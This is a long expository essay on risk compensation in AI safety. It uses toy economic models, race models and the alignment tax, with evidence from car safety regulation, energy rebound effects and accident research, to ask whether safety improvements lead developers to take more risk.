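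The critique does not claim that differential acceleration will certainly do harm. Its author would view the approach more favourably given examples of a narrow skill that improved in language models without a more general mechanism that others could reuse. Until then, the author prefers direct work on alignment, which would also help with handing research over to AI.

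## Why a developer may take more risk after a safety improvement

RLHF made models more useful as well as better behaved, so companies had an obvious reason to build on it. But risk compensation can occur even when a method only prevents accidents, because the added safety can lead a developer to build a more powerful system or release one it would otherwise have held back. How much of the safety gain this offsets depends on what the developer wants and what was stopping it from going further.

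### Choosing how far to go

The following model is an illustration, and its percentages are not forecasts. A developer chooses how capable to make a system, which we can write as a number x. The quality of the available safety methods is s, and:

chance of no disaster = e^(−x/s)

The risk of a disaster rises with capability, x, and falls as safety methods, s, improve. If x and s are both 1, the risk is 63%. If researchers double s and the developer keeps x the same, the risk falls to 39%.

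But the developer may raise x when safety improves. Suppose the system is worth x to the developer if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. The developer then chooses x to maximize x × e^(−x/s). A small increase in x raises the benefit at a proportional rate of 1/x and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of 1/s. The expected value peaks where these rates are equal, at x = s. When s doubles, the developer doubles x, so the risk stays at about 63% and the offset fraction is 1, however good the safety methods become.

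This result holds only if the benefit grows without limit, and many benefits level off. For example, more capability would add little to a translation program that already gets 99 sentences in 100 right. A benefit of 1 − e^(−x) behaves this way, rising quickly at first and never exceeding 1. More capability then adds benefit at a rate of e^(−x) and loses it through extra risk at a rate of (1 − e^(−x))/s. The two rates are equal at x = ln(1 + s).

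When s goes from 1 to 2, x rises from 0.69 to 1.10, which is well short of double. The risk falls from 50% to 42%, but it would have fallen to 29% if x had stayed the same, so the offset fraction is about 0.63. The fraction shrinks as safety methods improve, because there is less to gain from extra capability. When s goes from 10 to 20, the risk falls from 21% to 14%, compared with 11% if x had stayed the same, and the offset fraction is only 0.28.

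The exact formula for risk matters less. If the chance of no disaster is 1 − x²/s and the benefit is again x, the developer's best choice leaves a 33% risk of disaster whatever the value of s, so the added capability again offsets the whole safety gain. Under both formulas, a developer with better safety methods can have more capability at the same risk. This gives the developer a reason to choose more capability, much as people tend to buy more of a thing when its price falls.

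### How an improvement can raise the risk

Backfire is easiest to see when the developer has a yes-or-no choice. Suppose that it gains 1 if it deploys a system successfully and loses 4 if the system causes a disaster. With a risk p, deployment is worth (1 − p) − 4p on average, which is positive only if p is below 20%. At a risk of 25% the developer keeps the system in the laboratory, and nobody is in danger from it. If researchers then cut the risk to 15%, the developer deploys, and the actual risk goes from 0 to 15%. (The offset fraction has no value here. Without a change in behaviour the risk would have stayed at 0, so there was no expected fall to divide by.)

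Which systems a safety method improves also matters. Suppose that the developer can choose between two systems, and again loses 4 in a disaster:

| | Gain if successful | Risk | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest system | 1 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Powerful system | 2 | 30% | 0.2 |

The developer chooses the modest system. If a new method halves both risks, the modest system is worth 0.75 and the powerful one 1.1, so the developer switches and the risk rises from 10% to 15%. The risk was expected to fall by 5 percentage points but rose by 5 instead, so the offset fraction is 2. A method that worked only on the modest system would have cut the risk to 5% without causing a switch.

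A published model of a single laboratory uses the first formula above and adds one thing. In the illustration, a disaster was no worse for the developer than building nothing, which is hard to believe if the disaster might kill everyone. Let a world without the system be worth k more than a disaster. The best choice is then x = s − k, or no system at all if s is below k. The table takes k as 1, and also shows what happens if no developer can usefully go beyond x = 3:

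| Quality of safety methods (s) | Risk with no limit on capability | Risk with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 62% | 10% |

If there is no limit, every safety improvement makes disaster more likely, but if there is one, improvements raise the risk only until the developer reaches the limit, and further improvements then lower it. Aviation has probably followed the pattern with a limit. If aircraft still crashed as often as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so very few people would die in crashes. Once flying was safe enough to become common, further improvements saved lives because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

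In this model, then, a safety improvement can backfire only if the developer would rather have no system than a disaster and is building much less than it would if there were no danger. One reader doubted the second condition. He thought AI developers were holding back very little, so after a safety improvement they would do the same things more safely. The model's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but he expected more restraint, and therefore stronger compensation, once developers could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a large risk. Companies' published safety thresholds would count as this kind of restraint if the companies keep to them.

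The same reader pointed out that safety research also teaches people how dangerous systems are. If one developer in ten wrongly believes a system is safe, that developer may be the one to release it. Research that gives all ten a similar and accurate picture of the danger makes this less likely, even if it also makes the system somewhat safer to use. The author replied that, if most safety work has this effect, the worry about compensation is a reason to make sure it continues to.

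Mistaken beliefs also change the results. If the developer in the first illustration, where x = s, always thinks its methods are twice as good as they are, it chooses x = 2s, and the risk is 86% instead of 63%. The risk is still the same for every value of s, so improving the methods doesn't change it. An improvement raises the risk if the developer overestimates the improvement itself. If s goes from 1 to 2 and the developer believes it has gone from 1 to 4, the developer quadruples x and the risk rises from 63% to 86%. If it believes that s has risen only to 1.4, the risk falls to about 50%. An improvement can therefore do more good when developers underestimate it.

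A company may also need months or years to build the more powerful system that a new safety method allows, and the risk is lower in the meantime.

### When most of the harm falls on others

Taking more risk can be reasonable. In the yes-or-no example, the improvement raised the developer's average payoff from 0 to 0.25. If the developer bore all the harm and received all the benefit, its choice would be as reasonable as a traveller's decision to accept a small chance of a crash.

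AI developers would bear only a small part of the harm from a large disaster. Suppose that a successful system is worth 2 to everyone together, including the developer's 1, and that a disaster costs everyone together 20, including the developer's 4:

| Risk | Value to the developer | Value to everyone | Does the developer deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.25 | −3.5 | no |
| 15% | 0.25 | −1.3 | yes |
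| 5% | 0.75 | 0.9 | yes |

Society as a whole would want deployment only if the risk were below about 9%, while the developer would deploy at any risk below 20%. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the range in between the "dangerous valley". A safety improvement that cuts a system's risk from 25% to 15% takes society into the valley, and a further cut to 5% takes it out.

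A developer can enter the valley when it decides to start or continue a training run, as well as when it releases a system, because a system may be dangerous during training. A regulator that weighs the benefits of a system more heavily than its dangers can make the same mistake as a company.

A developer that cares even less about harm to others doesn't necessarily compensate more. If it would lose only 0.25 in a disaster, it deploys at any risk below 80%. It would have released the system at 25% anyway, so the improvement to 15% is a pure gain. Selfishness makes the level of risk worse in every case, but it makes a safety improvement backfire only when the developer is close to its own threshold.

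Guest and colleagues would deal with the valley by changing who decides. A government could refuse a licence to any system whose risk is more than society will accept, though this helps only if the authority can measure risk well enough to tell 15% from 5%. It could also restrict access to very large groups of computers, so that fewer companies can make the decision. Companies could protect their models from theft, and they could promise to share profits above some very high level, so that they have less to gain from a gamble. Guest and colleagues expect that, with such measures in place, support for alignment work would do far more good than harm.

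They treat a false sense of security as a separate problem. In the valley, the developer may understand the risk and accept it, whereas a developer with a false sense of security underestimates the risk. Their example is Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which they think RLHF could have made less blatantly misaligned. Sydney's failures made many people aware of alignment problems and did little harm, but a well-behaved Sydney might have persuaded people that the same techniques would control much more powerful systems.

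### What competition adds

Competition can lead a developer to use risk margin it would rather keep. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each can build a cautious system, which never causes a disaster, or a bold one, which can cause a disaster but always beats a cautious rival. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses 1.

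A developer without a rival would build the cautious system, because it gets the prize anyway. If two developers compete and both are cautious, each has an average payoff of 0.5. A developer that switches to the bold system while the other stays cautious gets (1 − p) − p on average, where p is the bold system's risk of disaster. At a risk of 30% this is 0.4, so both can remain cautious as long as each trusts the other. If researchers cut the risk to 20%, it rises to 0.6 and both switch. The chance that at least one system causes a disaster is then 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Each developer's average payoff falls from 0.5 to −0.04, so the safer method leaves both worse off.

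After the switch, though, neither developer has a riskier option to move to. Cutting each system's risk from 20% to 5% therefore lowers the total risk from 36% to about 10%, with no offsetting increase.

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) starts from a similar hypothetical puzzle, in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company and government, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The tool lets people explore a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, in which companies can accept more risk for better performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company get the same performance with less risk. But if its rivals use the breakthrough to improve performance instead, it will lose customers unless it does the same.

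The safety gain lasts once companies reach what Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool, calls a performance boundary, where further performance would cost more than it is worth. Companies at this boundary have no reason to take more risk when safety improves. Companies that care little about safety are probably there already, so any safety improvement makes them less dangerous. Companies that hold back out of caution can still respond by taking more risk, so a small improvement may not make them any safer, and only a large one is sure to.

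Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement might also help researchers move the boundary outwards, as RLHF arguably did, which would give companies room to increase performance. But in the group's model, a safety improvement backfires only if it works equally well at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. Its model gives much stronger support to the claim that competition can use up a safety gain than to the claim that safety research makes things worse.

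In the most extreme races, risk may stop affecting developers' decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it. It finds that each competitor then faces the same risk whether it deploys now or waits, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. The race doesn't slow down, however large the risk is. But developers also have no reason to speed up when researchers reduce the risk, so there would be no risk compensation either.

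Companies might also agree, openly or tacitly, to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to pace their progress so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to. In its model, safety advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. Each firm may keep to a safe pace because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. But better safety research alone doesn't guarantee that they will, because the firms may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

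### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that are trying to be first to use a new military technology. Each state learns more about the technology over time. At any point, each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology safely.

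In their main example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, one state starts ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The published settings imply the following results, assuming that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon:

| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
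|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version. | about 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once. | about 17% |

The states' behaviour changes at risks of about 17% and 20%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% crosses both points, so this modest safety improvement makes disaster four times as likely. Below 17%, the states are already using their most powerful versions, so further improvements make the race safer again.

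More hostile states hold back only when the danger is greater. Safety research is therefore more likely to help between bitter enemies, who are already taking the largest risks they can, than between states with milder differences, whose restraint it may undo. Reducing hostility never makes the race more dangerous in the model, and often makes it safer.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better to share a safety method with rival powers only once it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially. They also suggest that researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the dangerous one. The second lesson seems easier to follow, since it doesn't require anybody to know where the thresholds are.

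The model also predicts when a gap between competitors is dangerous. A state that is far behind tends to give up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is close enough to have a real chance, it may gamble on a version it barely understands. If it then catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. When the states are less hostile, the laggard usually waits, so the race becomes riskier when it catches up.

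*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested something similar with people, most of them from South Africa and Poland, who raced in pairs. Falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, and participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. If real developers were that hard to deter, they would have little caution for a safety improvement to reduce. But the participants were playing a game, and a company's directors might be more careful when facing a real disaster, or less careful with billions of dollars at stake.

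Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are usually more dangerous when a slight performance advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. A developer in such a race has more to gain from giving up a little of its safety margin to improve performance slightly.

### How the alignment tax changes as systems improve

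So far, the models treat safety methods as something that researchers supply and the developer simply uses. Developers also have to pay for safety, and the alignment tax (some papers call it the safety tax) may rise as systems become more capable. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors that divide their computing power, or compute, between performance and safety:

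performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

chance of no disaster = safety ÷ (1 + safety)

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how well each responds to more compute. The important number is θ (theta), which sets how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one, and if θ is negative, it is easier.

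Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has a safety level of 9, so the chance of no disaster is 90%. Compute then becomes cheap enough for the developer to use four times as much for performance and four times as much for safety, which doubles performance. If θ is 0.5, safety rises to 12.7 and the chance of no disaster rises to 93%. If θ is 1.5, safety falls to 6.4 and the chance falls to 86%, even though the developer uses four times as much compute for safety.

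To keep the chance at 90% in the second case, the developer would need eight times as much compute for safety. If it began with 10 computers on safety and 90 on performance, it would now need 80 and 360. The tax would double from 11% to 22% of the compute used for performance.

Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute lowers safety between identical competitors whenever θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. The same reasoning can apply to savings from quantisation, because a developer that needs less memory per parameter is in much the same position as one that pays less for memory. Whether engineering margin makes AI more dangerous would then depend mainly on how quickly the alignment tax rises with performance.

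They also examined subsidies for a single competitor. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may do the opposite. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, notes that a slight lead can be especially dangerous, since laggards may try to close the gap by spending less on safety. It suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better than just changing prices. The researchers found all these patterns by solving the model by computer for many different settings, and did not prove them.

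Nobody has a good estimate of θ for real AI systems. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning, and that training a model on written-out reasoning can severely damage its safety. Both findings suggest a positive tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal loss of general capability from a method that adds synthetic text to a model's training data. These studies measure the tax only for particular models and methods. To estimate θ, researchers would have to measure the tax for reaching the same level of safety in a series of increasingly capable models.

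### Whether developers really weigh risk this way

All these models assume that developers compare risk with reward and adjust when either changes. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris, examines when that assumption is accurate. It distinguishes better safety technology, which provides more safety for the same loss of usefulness, from a larger safety budget, which means the developer is willing to give up more usefulness for safety.

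Shlegeris uses the term "rushed reasonable developer" for a developer that cares about the right things but can't stop, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. For such a developer, taking more risk after a safety improvement may be the right decision. Suppose its own system carries a 10% risk of disaster and the competitor's carries a 15% risk. A new safety method cuts the developer's own risk to 5%. The developer then moves faster, which raises its own risk to 8% but cuts the competitor's to 7%. The offset fraction for its own system is 0.6, but the sum of the two risks has fallen from 25% to 15%. At the old pace, it would have fallen only to 20%.

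Shlegeris also argues that capability gains can increase such a developer's safety budget. A company with a two-year lead gains less from another month of progress than one with a two-week lead, so it gives up less by spending that month on safety. This reverses the argument about slack, because capabilities work creates the margin that safety work uses. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice, since discoveries spread to competitors through products, new employees, conversation and hacking.

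Other developers care much less about the risk and make concessions only under pressure. Employees might threaten to resign unless the company adopts safety measures, and the company might agree up to some total cost. If the employees choose the measures, they will pick the ones that prevent the most harm for that cost. Better safety technology then lets them prevent more harm for the same cost, without giving the company room to take more risk.

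Suppose a company uses 10 of its 200 computers for safety checks, and a new method halves the computing each check needs. If the company has a fixed safety budget, it keeps using 10 computers and runs twice as many checks, so all the benefit goes to safety. If it has a fixed safety standard instead, it runs the same checks on 5 computers and uses the other 5 for a larger model, so all the benefit goes to capabilities.

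*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a laboratory that, at full speed, puts half its compute into capability research and 5% into safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows that if a laboratory increases the safety share by taking compute from customers, the dates of new capabilities don't change. Taking the compute from capability research delays those dates and gives safety research more time.

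Regulators, the public and poorly informed employees may instead press for measures that are easy to explain and check, whatever these do for safety. A company that wants to satisfy them will choose the cheapest measure that does so. An excellent method could then go unused, leaving no safety gain to offset. A visible but weak method could backfire because these groups mistakenly believe it has lowered the risk, and their reassurance lets the company release a riskier system.

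Shlegeris doubts that regulation will fix this by setting a maximum risk. He expects companies to impose something like a 10 or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year. He thinks regulators who believed this would consider it insane and do something much more drastic than set a limit. So if a company did pass an official test showing that its risk was below the limit, he would suspect that the test was inaccurate. A test that understates the risk would have the same effect as the exaggerated improvement described earlier.

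Alternatively, developers may not be weighing the risk of catastrophe at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competing AI firms largely seem to be taking a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. A developer that isn't thinking about a risk won't notice when it falls, so it has no reason to take more risk in response, and the full safety gain remains.

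The same paper proposes that governments require AI companies to insure against catastrophes, because insurers would insist on minimum safety measures. If premiums also rose with the risk, companies could no longer ignore it, and they would probably drop their most dangerous plans. But a safety improvement would then lower the premium for a more powerful system, so companies that had previously ignored the risk would begin to compensate for the improvement by taking more risk.

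## How much of the gain was lost in cars, energy use and engineered systems

Nobody has measured how AI developers respond when a safeguard improves, but researchers have measured how drivers respond to safer cars and how households and industries respond to more efficient machines. Their results show how large the offset fraction has been in those cases, and how hard it is to measure even with good records.

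### Peltzman and the American car standards

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman examined the results in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). He assumed that drivers trade safety against speed, so a driver in a better-protected car might drive faster. He compared the trend in road deaths with economic and other conditions to estimate what would have happened without the rules.

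Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. He argued that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset any lives the rules saved inside them, an offset fraction of about 1. Economists still call this kind of offsetting response the Peltzman effect.

Other researchers soon challenged the result, including Robertson (1977) in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated the model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in crashes instead of national trends. Cars built to the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists,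 whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it, which puts the fraction of the gain lost above 0 and well below 1. The later studies mainly count against Peltzman's claim that drivers' response used up the whole gain. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, calls his results "since proven to be erroneous", which goes too far if it means that drivers don't respond at all.

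### Taxis, airbags and seat belts

National figures also don't show who drives the safer cars. If careful people buy them first, those cars will have fewer crashes whatever their equipment. A study of taxi drivers in Munich avoided this problem by randomly assigning them cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

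The two groups of taxis had about the same overall crash rate in 1981–83, but different kinds of crash. If taxis should have benefited as much as other cars, the offset fraction was around 1. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a report on the study, identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

Random assignment gives this study the strongest design of the road studies, but it doesn't prove that driver behaviour caused the result. The data on behaviour came from 1985–86, after the crash data. Some drivers may also have used the new brakes badly, in which case there was a smaller gain to lose than the engineers expected. And taxi drivers have an unusual reason to hurry, since a quicker trip leaves time for another fare.

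Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, instead surveyed 1,307 ordinary drivers in Washington State and matched their answers to accident records for 1992–96. In that period, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy both devices, and the statistical model allowed for this. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

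The data can't support so firm a conclusion. The original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and nobody recorded how fast the drivers went. The best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an accident by 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. Winston and colleagues give the reduction that engineers had predicted as 20% in one place and as much as 40% in another, so the offset fraction is 0 by the first figure and up to 0.5 by the second. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 69% fall to a 29% rise, which is consistent with no loss, full loss or backfire.

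If these drivers did go faster, their journeys were shorter. Winston and colleagues stress that this is a real benefit, though not the one airbag designers intended. An offset fraction measures only the safety that people gave up and leaves out what they gained in exchange.

Seat-belt laws provide much more data. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used figures for all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States passed their laws in different years, which made it easier to separate the effect of belts from national trends. Belts protect only people inside the car, so if they made people drive carelessly, more pedestrians and cyclists would die as belt use rose.

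When Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that seat belt laws had produced, they found that occupant deaths fell and that there was no significant effect on people outside cars. In a simple comparison, states with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, but this may be because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous.

A rough calculation from their figures suggests that an undetected rise in deaths among people outside cars could have offset about a fifth of the occupant lives saved. Each 1% rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13%, or some 46 of the 35,000 a year. At the top of the 95% range, it would also have raised deaths among people outside cars by 0.2%, or 10 of the 5,000 a year. Belted drivers may also have taken risks that killed only themselves. This test would miss those deaths because the occupant figures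 show only the net saving.

The study also shows how easily an exaggerated forecast can be mistaken for risk compensation. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. The government's estimate was 5,536. Cohen and Einav trace the gap to the government's method, which inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes. Treating the government's figure as the expected gain would give an offset fraction between 0.46 and 0.73, but most of that probably reflects the exaggerated forecast rather than riskier driving.

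In one version of their analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% in states that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, a result that remains unexplained. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that these stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Most versions again showed no effect on anyone else. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states moved from a weaker law to a stricter one. Drivers may therefore have compensated somewhat, but much too little to cancel the benefit.

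### Jevons and the rebound effect

The worry that people will use up an efficiency gain dates back at least to 1865, when the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. In the Scottish iron industry, one of his examples, the coal needed for each ton of iron had fallen to less than a third of its earlier level, yet total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

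The offset fraction calculated from these figures is meaningless as a measure of what efficiency did, because railways and shipyards needed more iron anyway and nobody knows how much Scotland would have made with the old furnaces. It is more than 14, since consumption should have fallen by two thirds and instead rose by 900%.

The rebound effect, or lost part of the saving, depends on how much more people use a thing when it becomes cheaper. Suppose a factory burns 100 tons of coal and its engines become twice as efficient. The expected saving is 50 tons:

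| Change in the work the engines do | Coal burned | Offset fraction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 tons | 0 |
| rises by 20% | 60 tons | 0.2 |
| doubles | 100 tons | 1 |
| triples | 150 tons | 2 |

Jevons was in effect claiming that Britain was in the last row of the table. Modern households are usually closer to the second row. A family with a better boiler may keep the house a little warmer, but it won't heat the rooms beyond what is comfortable just because heating costs less. It may also spend the money it saves on something else that uses energy, such as a flight.

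*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2016) puts the total of these consumer responses at roughly 20 to 40% of the expected saving and finds little support for backfire. It also separates efficiency gains that cost nothing from gains that buyers have to pay for. If an efficient fridge costs more, its owner has less left to spend on other things that use energy, so the rebound is smaller.

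Estimates for whole economies are higher. When many people burn less fuel, its price falls and others burn more, and cheaper energy can also speed up growth. In a 2021 review of 33 studies, Brockway and colleagues concluded that such effects may erode more than half of the expected savings. Also in 2021, Bruns, Moneta and Stern estimated a rebound of around 100% for the United States within about four years. Both estimates rest on stronger assumptions than the household studies do. The first relies largely on economic models, and the second depends on inferring efficiency gains from changes in energy use that prices and output don't explain. Still, this matters for AI, because a study of how one company uses a saving could miss most of the effects elsewhere.

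### Stretched systems and the drift towards accidents

Safety researchers who study accidents in complex workplaces describe a similar effect, the law of stretched systems, which David Woods and Erik Hollnagel helped to popularise. It holds that every system operates at the limit of its capacity. When something improves, people use the improvement to work faster until no spare capacity is left.

Suppose a hospital scan takes 30 minutes, so a scanner can handle 16 patients in an eight-hour day. A new machine takes 20 minutes. The hospital could still book 16 patients and keep 2 hours and 40 minutes free for emergencies. If it books 24 instead, an emergency disrupts the schedule as much as before, and more patients are waiting when it happens.

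In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a fuller account of the pressures. He pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff can't cope with the work beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both pressures push the work towards the accident boundary.

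Nobody can see exactly where that boundary is. When a worker skips a check, other precautions usually catch the mistake, so the shortcut comes to look safe. One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He argued that such disasters come from a steady drift under commercial pressure rather than a chance combination of errors.

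In Rasmussen's model, the safety margin can disappear even if nothing has improved, so the model doesn't clearly support the argument that capabilities progress uses up safety gains. An AI company that became steadily less careful under pressure from rivals might have done so without any new safety research. In that case, the research would have left the company safer than it would otherwise have been.

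Both accounts rest on case studies, and investigators mostly study organisations that have had accidents. A hospital that left its new scanner idle for part of the day would never appear in an accident report. The researchers also had no estimate of how much safety each improvement should have added, so we can't calculate what fraction was offset. The claim about "every system" is certainly too strong, because airliners carry reserve fuel on every flight. The rules require it, even though the extra weight costs money.

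### What carries over to AI developers

The measured fraction of the gain that was lost ranges from about 0 for seat belts to about 1 for the Munich taxis and for some estimates of energy use. None of these figures can simply be applied to AI, but the reasons they differ are informative.

One reason is that the harm falls on different people. A driver who speeds up in a safer car risks his own life, and a family that turns up the heating pays the bill. An AI developer pays for additional computers, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. This raises the risk, but it doesn't necessarily lead developers to offset more of a safety gain.

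People also have to notice an improvement before they can respond to it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives an example: better brakes encourage drivers to go faster, while shatterproof windscreens don't. The evidence on this is thin. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, noted that little was known about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt.

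For AI, the distinction suggests that engineering margin is easier to use up than risk margin. Engineers who halve a model's memory use see the spare memory at once. But if a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, managers learn of the change only from a test report or a safety case, and they may overestimate or underestimate it.

Drivers don't all respond alike, either. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* examined a year of national records from Israel and found more speeding tickets among cars with safety systems, but only among cars that also had parking tickets. The link may not be causal. If it is, the people who compensate are mostly those who already break rules. A reckless minority makes little difference to the average across millions of drivers. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so one that compensates heavily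 could determine the total risk.

Demand for AI probably looks more like demand for iron in Jevons's example than demand for home heating. A house needs only so much heat, but customers keep finding new uses for cheaper computation, and the cost of running the best models has risen even as the price of a given result has fallen. The household figure of 20 to 40% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for savings in memory and computation. It is less relevant to safeguards that only prevent accidents, because a safeguard that costs money, like the more expensive fridge, leaves the buyer with less to spend on anything else.

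Road rules such as speed limits also stay the same when cars get better brakes, and their effect depends partly on enforcement. In Cohen and Einav's data, seat-belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop drivers just for not wearing one, and by 11 where they could not. AI companies, by contrast, write many of their own limits and can change them.

The effect of better brakes also depends on what the law limits. Suppose one country caps speed at 100 kilometres an hour, while another allows any speed from which the car can stop within 70 metres. Better brakes make drivers safer in the first country. In the second, they raise the legal speed, so a driver who always goes as fast as the law allows still needs 70 metres to stop.

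A limit on the computing power used to train a model works like the speed cap. A developer already at the limit can't use a safety improvement to do a larger training run, though it could still release the model more widely. A rule that permits any model whose measured risk is below some level works like the stopping-distance rule, and allows developers to offset the entire safety gain (an offset fraction of 1).

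## What AI companies do with time gained for safety

Time is a kind of slack that can't be saved for later. If a company delays a model by a month, the month passes whether or not anyone uses it for safety research. The value of the delay depends on whether more people could speed up the research, and on whether researchers can do the work before newer models exist.

### Research that has to happen in order

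Serial time is the calendar time that research needs, however many people work on it, because some steps must wait for others. Soares uses a toy model to show why it matters. Suppose aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, for instance with 180 researchers working for five years. The other 100 person-years are four projects that take 25 years each. The four can run at the same time, but extra staff can't shorten any of them.

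Soares gives an example in which researchers have just enough time to solve alignment if powerful AI is 26 years away. If a discovery brings it two years closer, they fail, even if the discovery also completes all the parallel work. Soares is responding to people who defend their research by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks they are usually giving up serial time to get more parallel work done, and that parallel work isn't what holds alignment back.

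The two lost years are decisive only because 26 is so close to 25. If AI were 40 years away, losing them would do no harm, and if it were 15 years away, alignment would fail anyway. Nobody knows the date, so suppose it is equally likely to fall at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The chance of having the full 25 years is then 62.5%, and bringing every date forward by two years cuts it to 57.5%. In return, researchers become more likely to finish the parallel work. If success at one kind of work doesn't affect success at the other, the chance of finishing both is:

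| Chance of finishing the parallel work | Without the speed-up | With the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, rising to 95% | 50% | 55% |
| 95%, rising to 100% | 59% | 57.5% |

The speed-up helps if researchers might well not have finished the parallel work without it, and does harm if they were almost certain to finish it anyway. Soares's argument therefore depends on his claim about the bottleneck as well as the claim that some work is serial.

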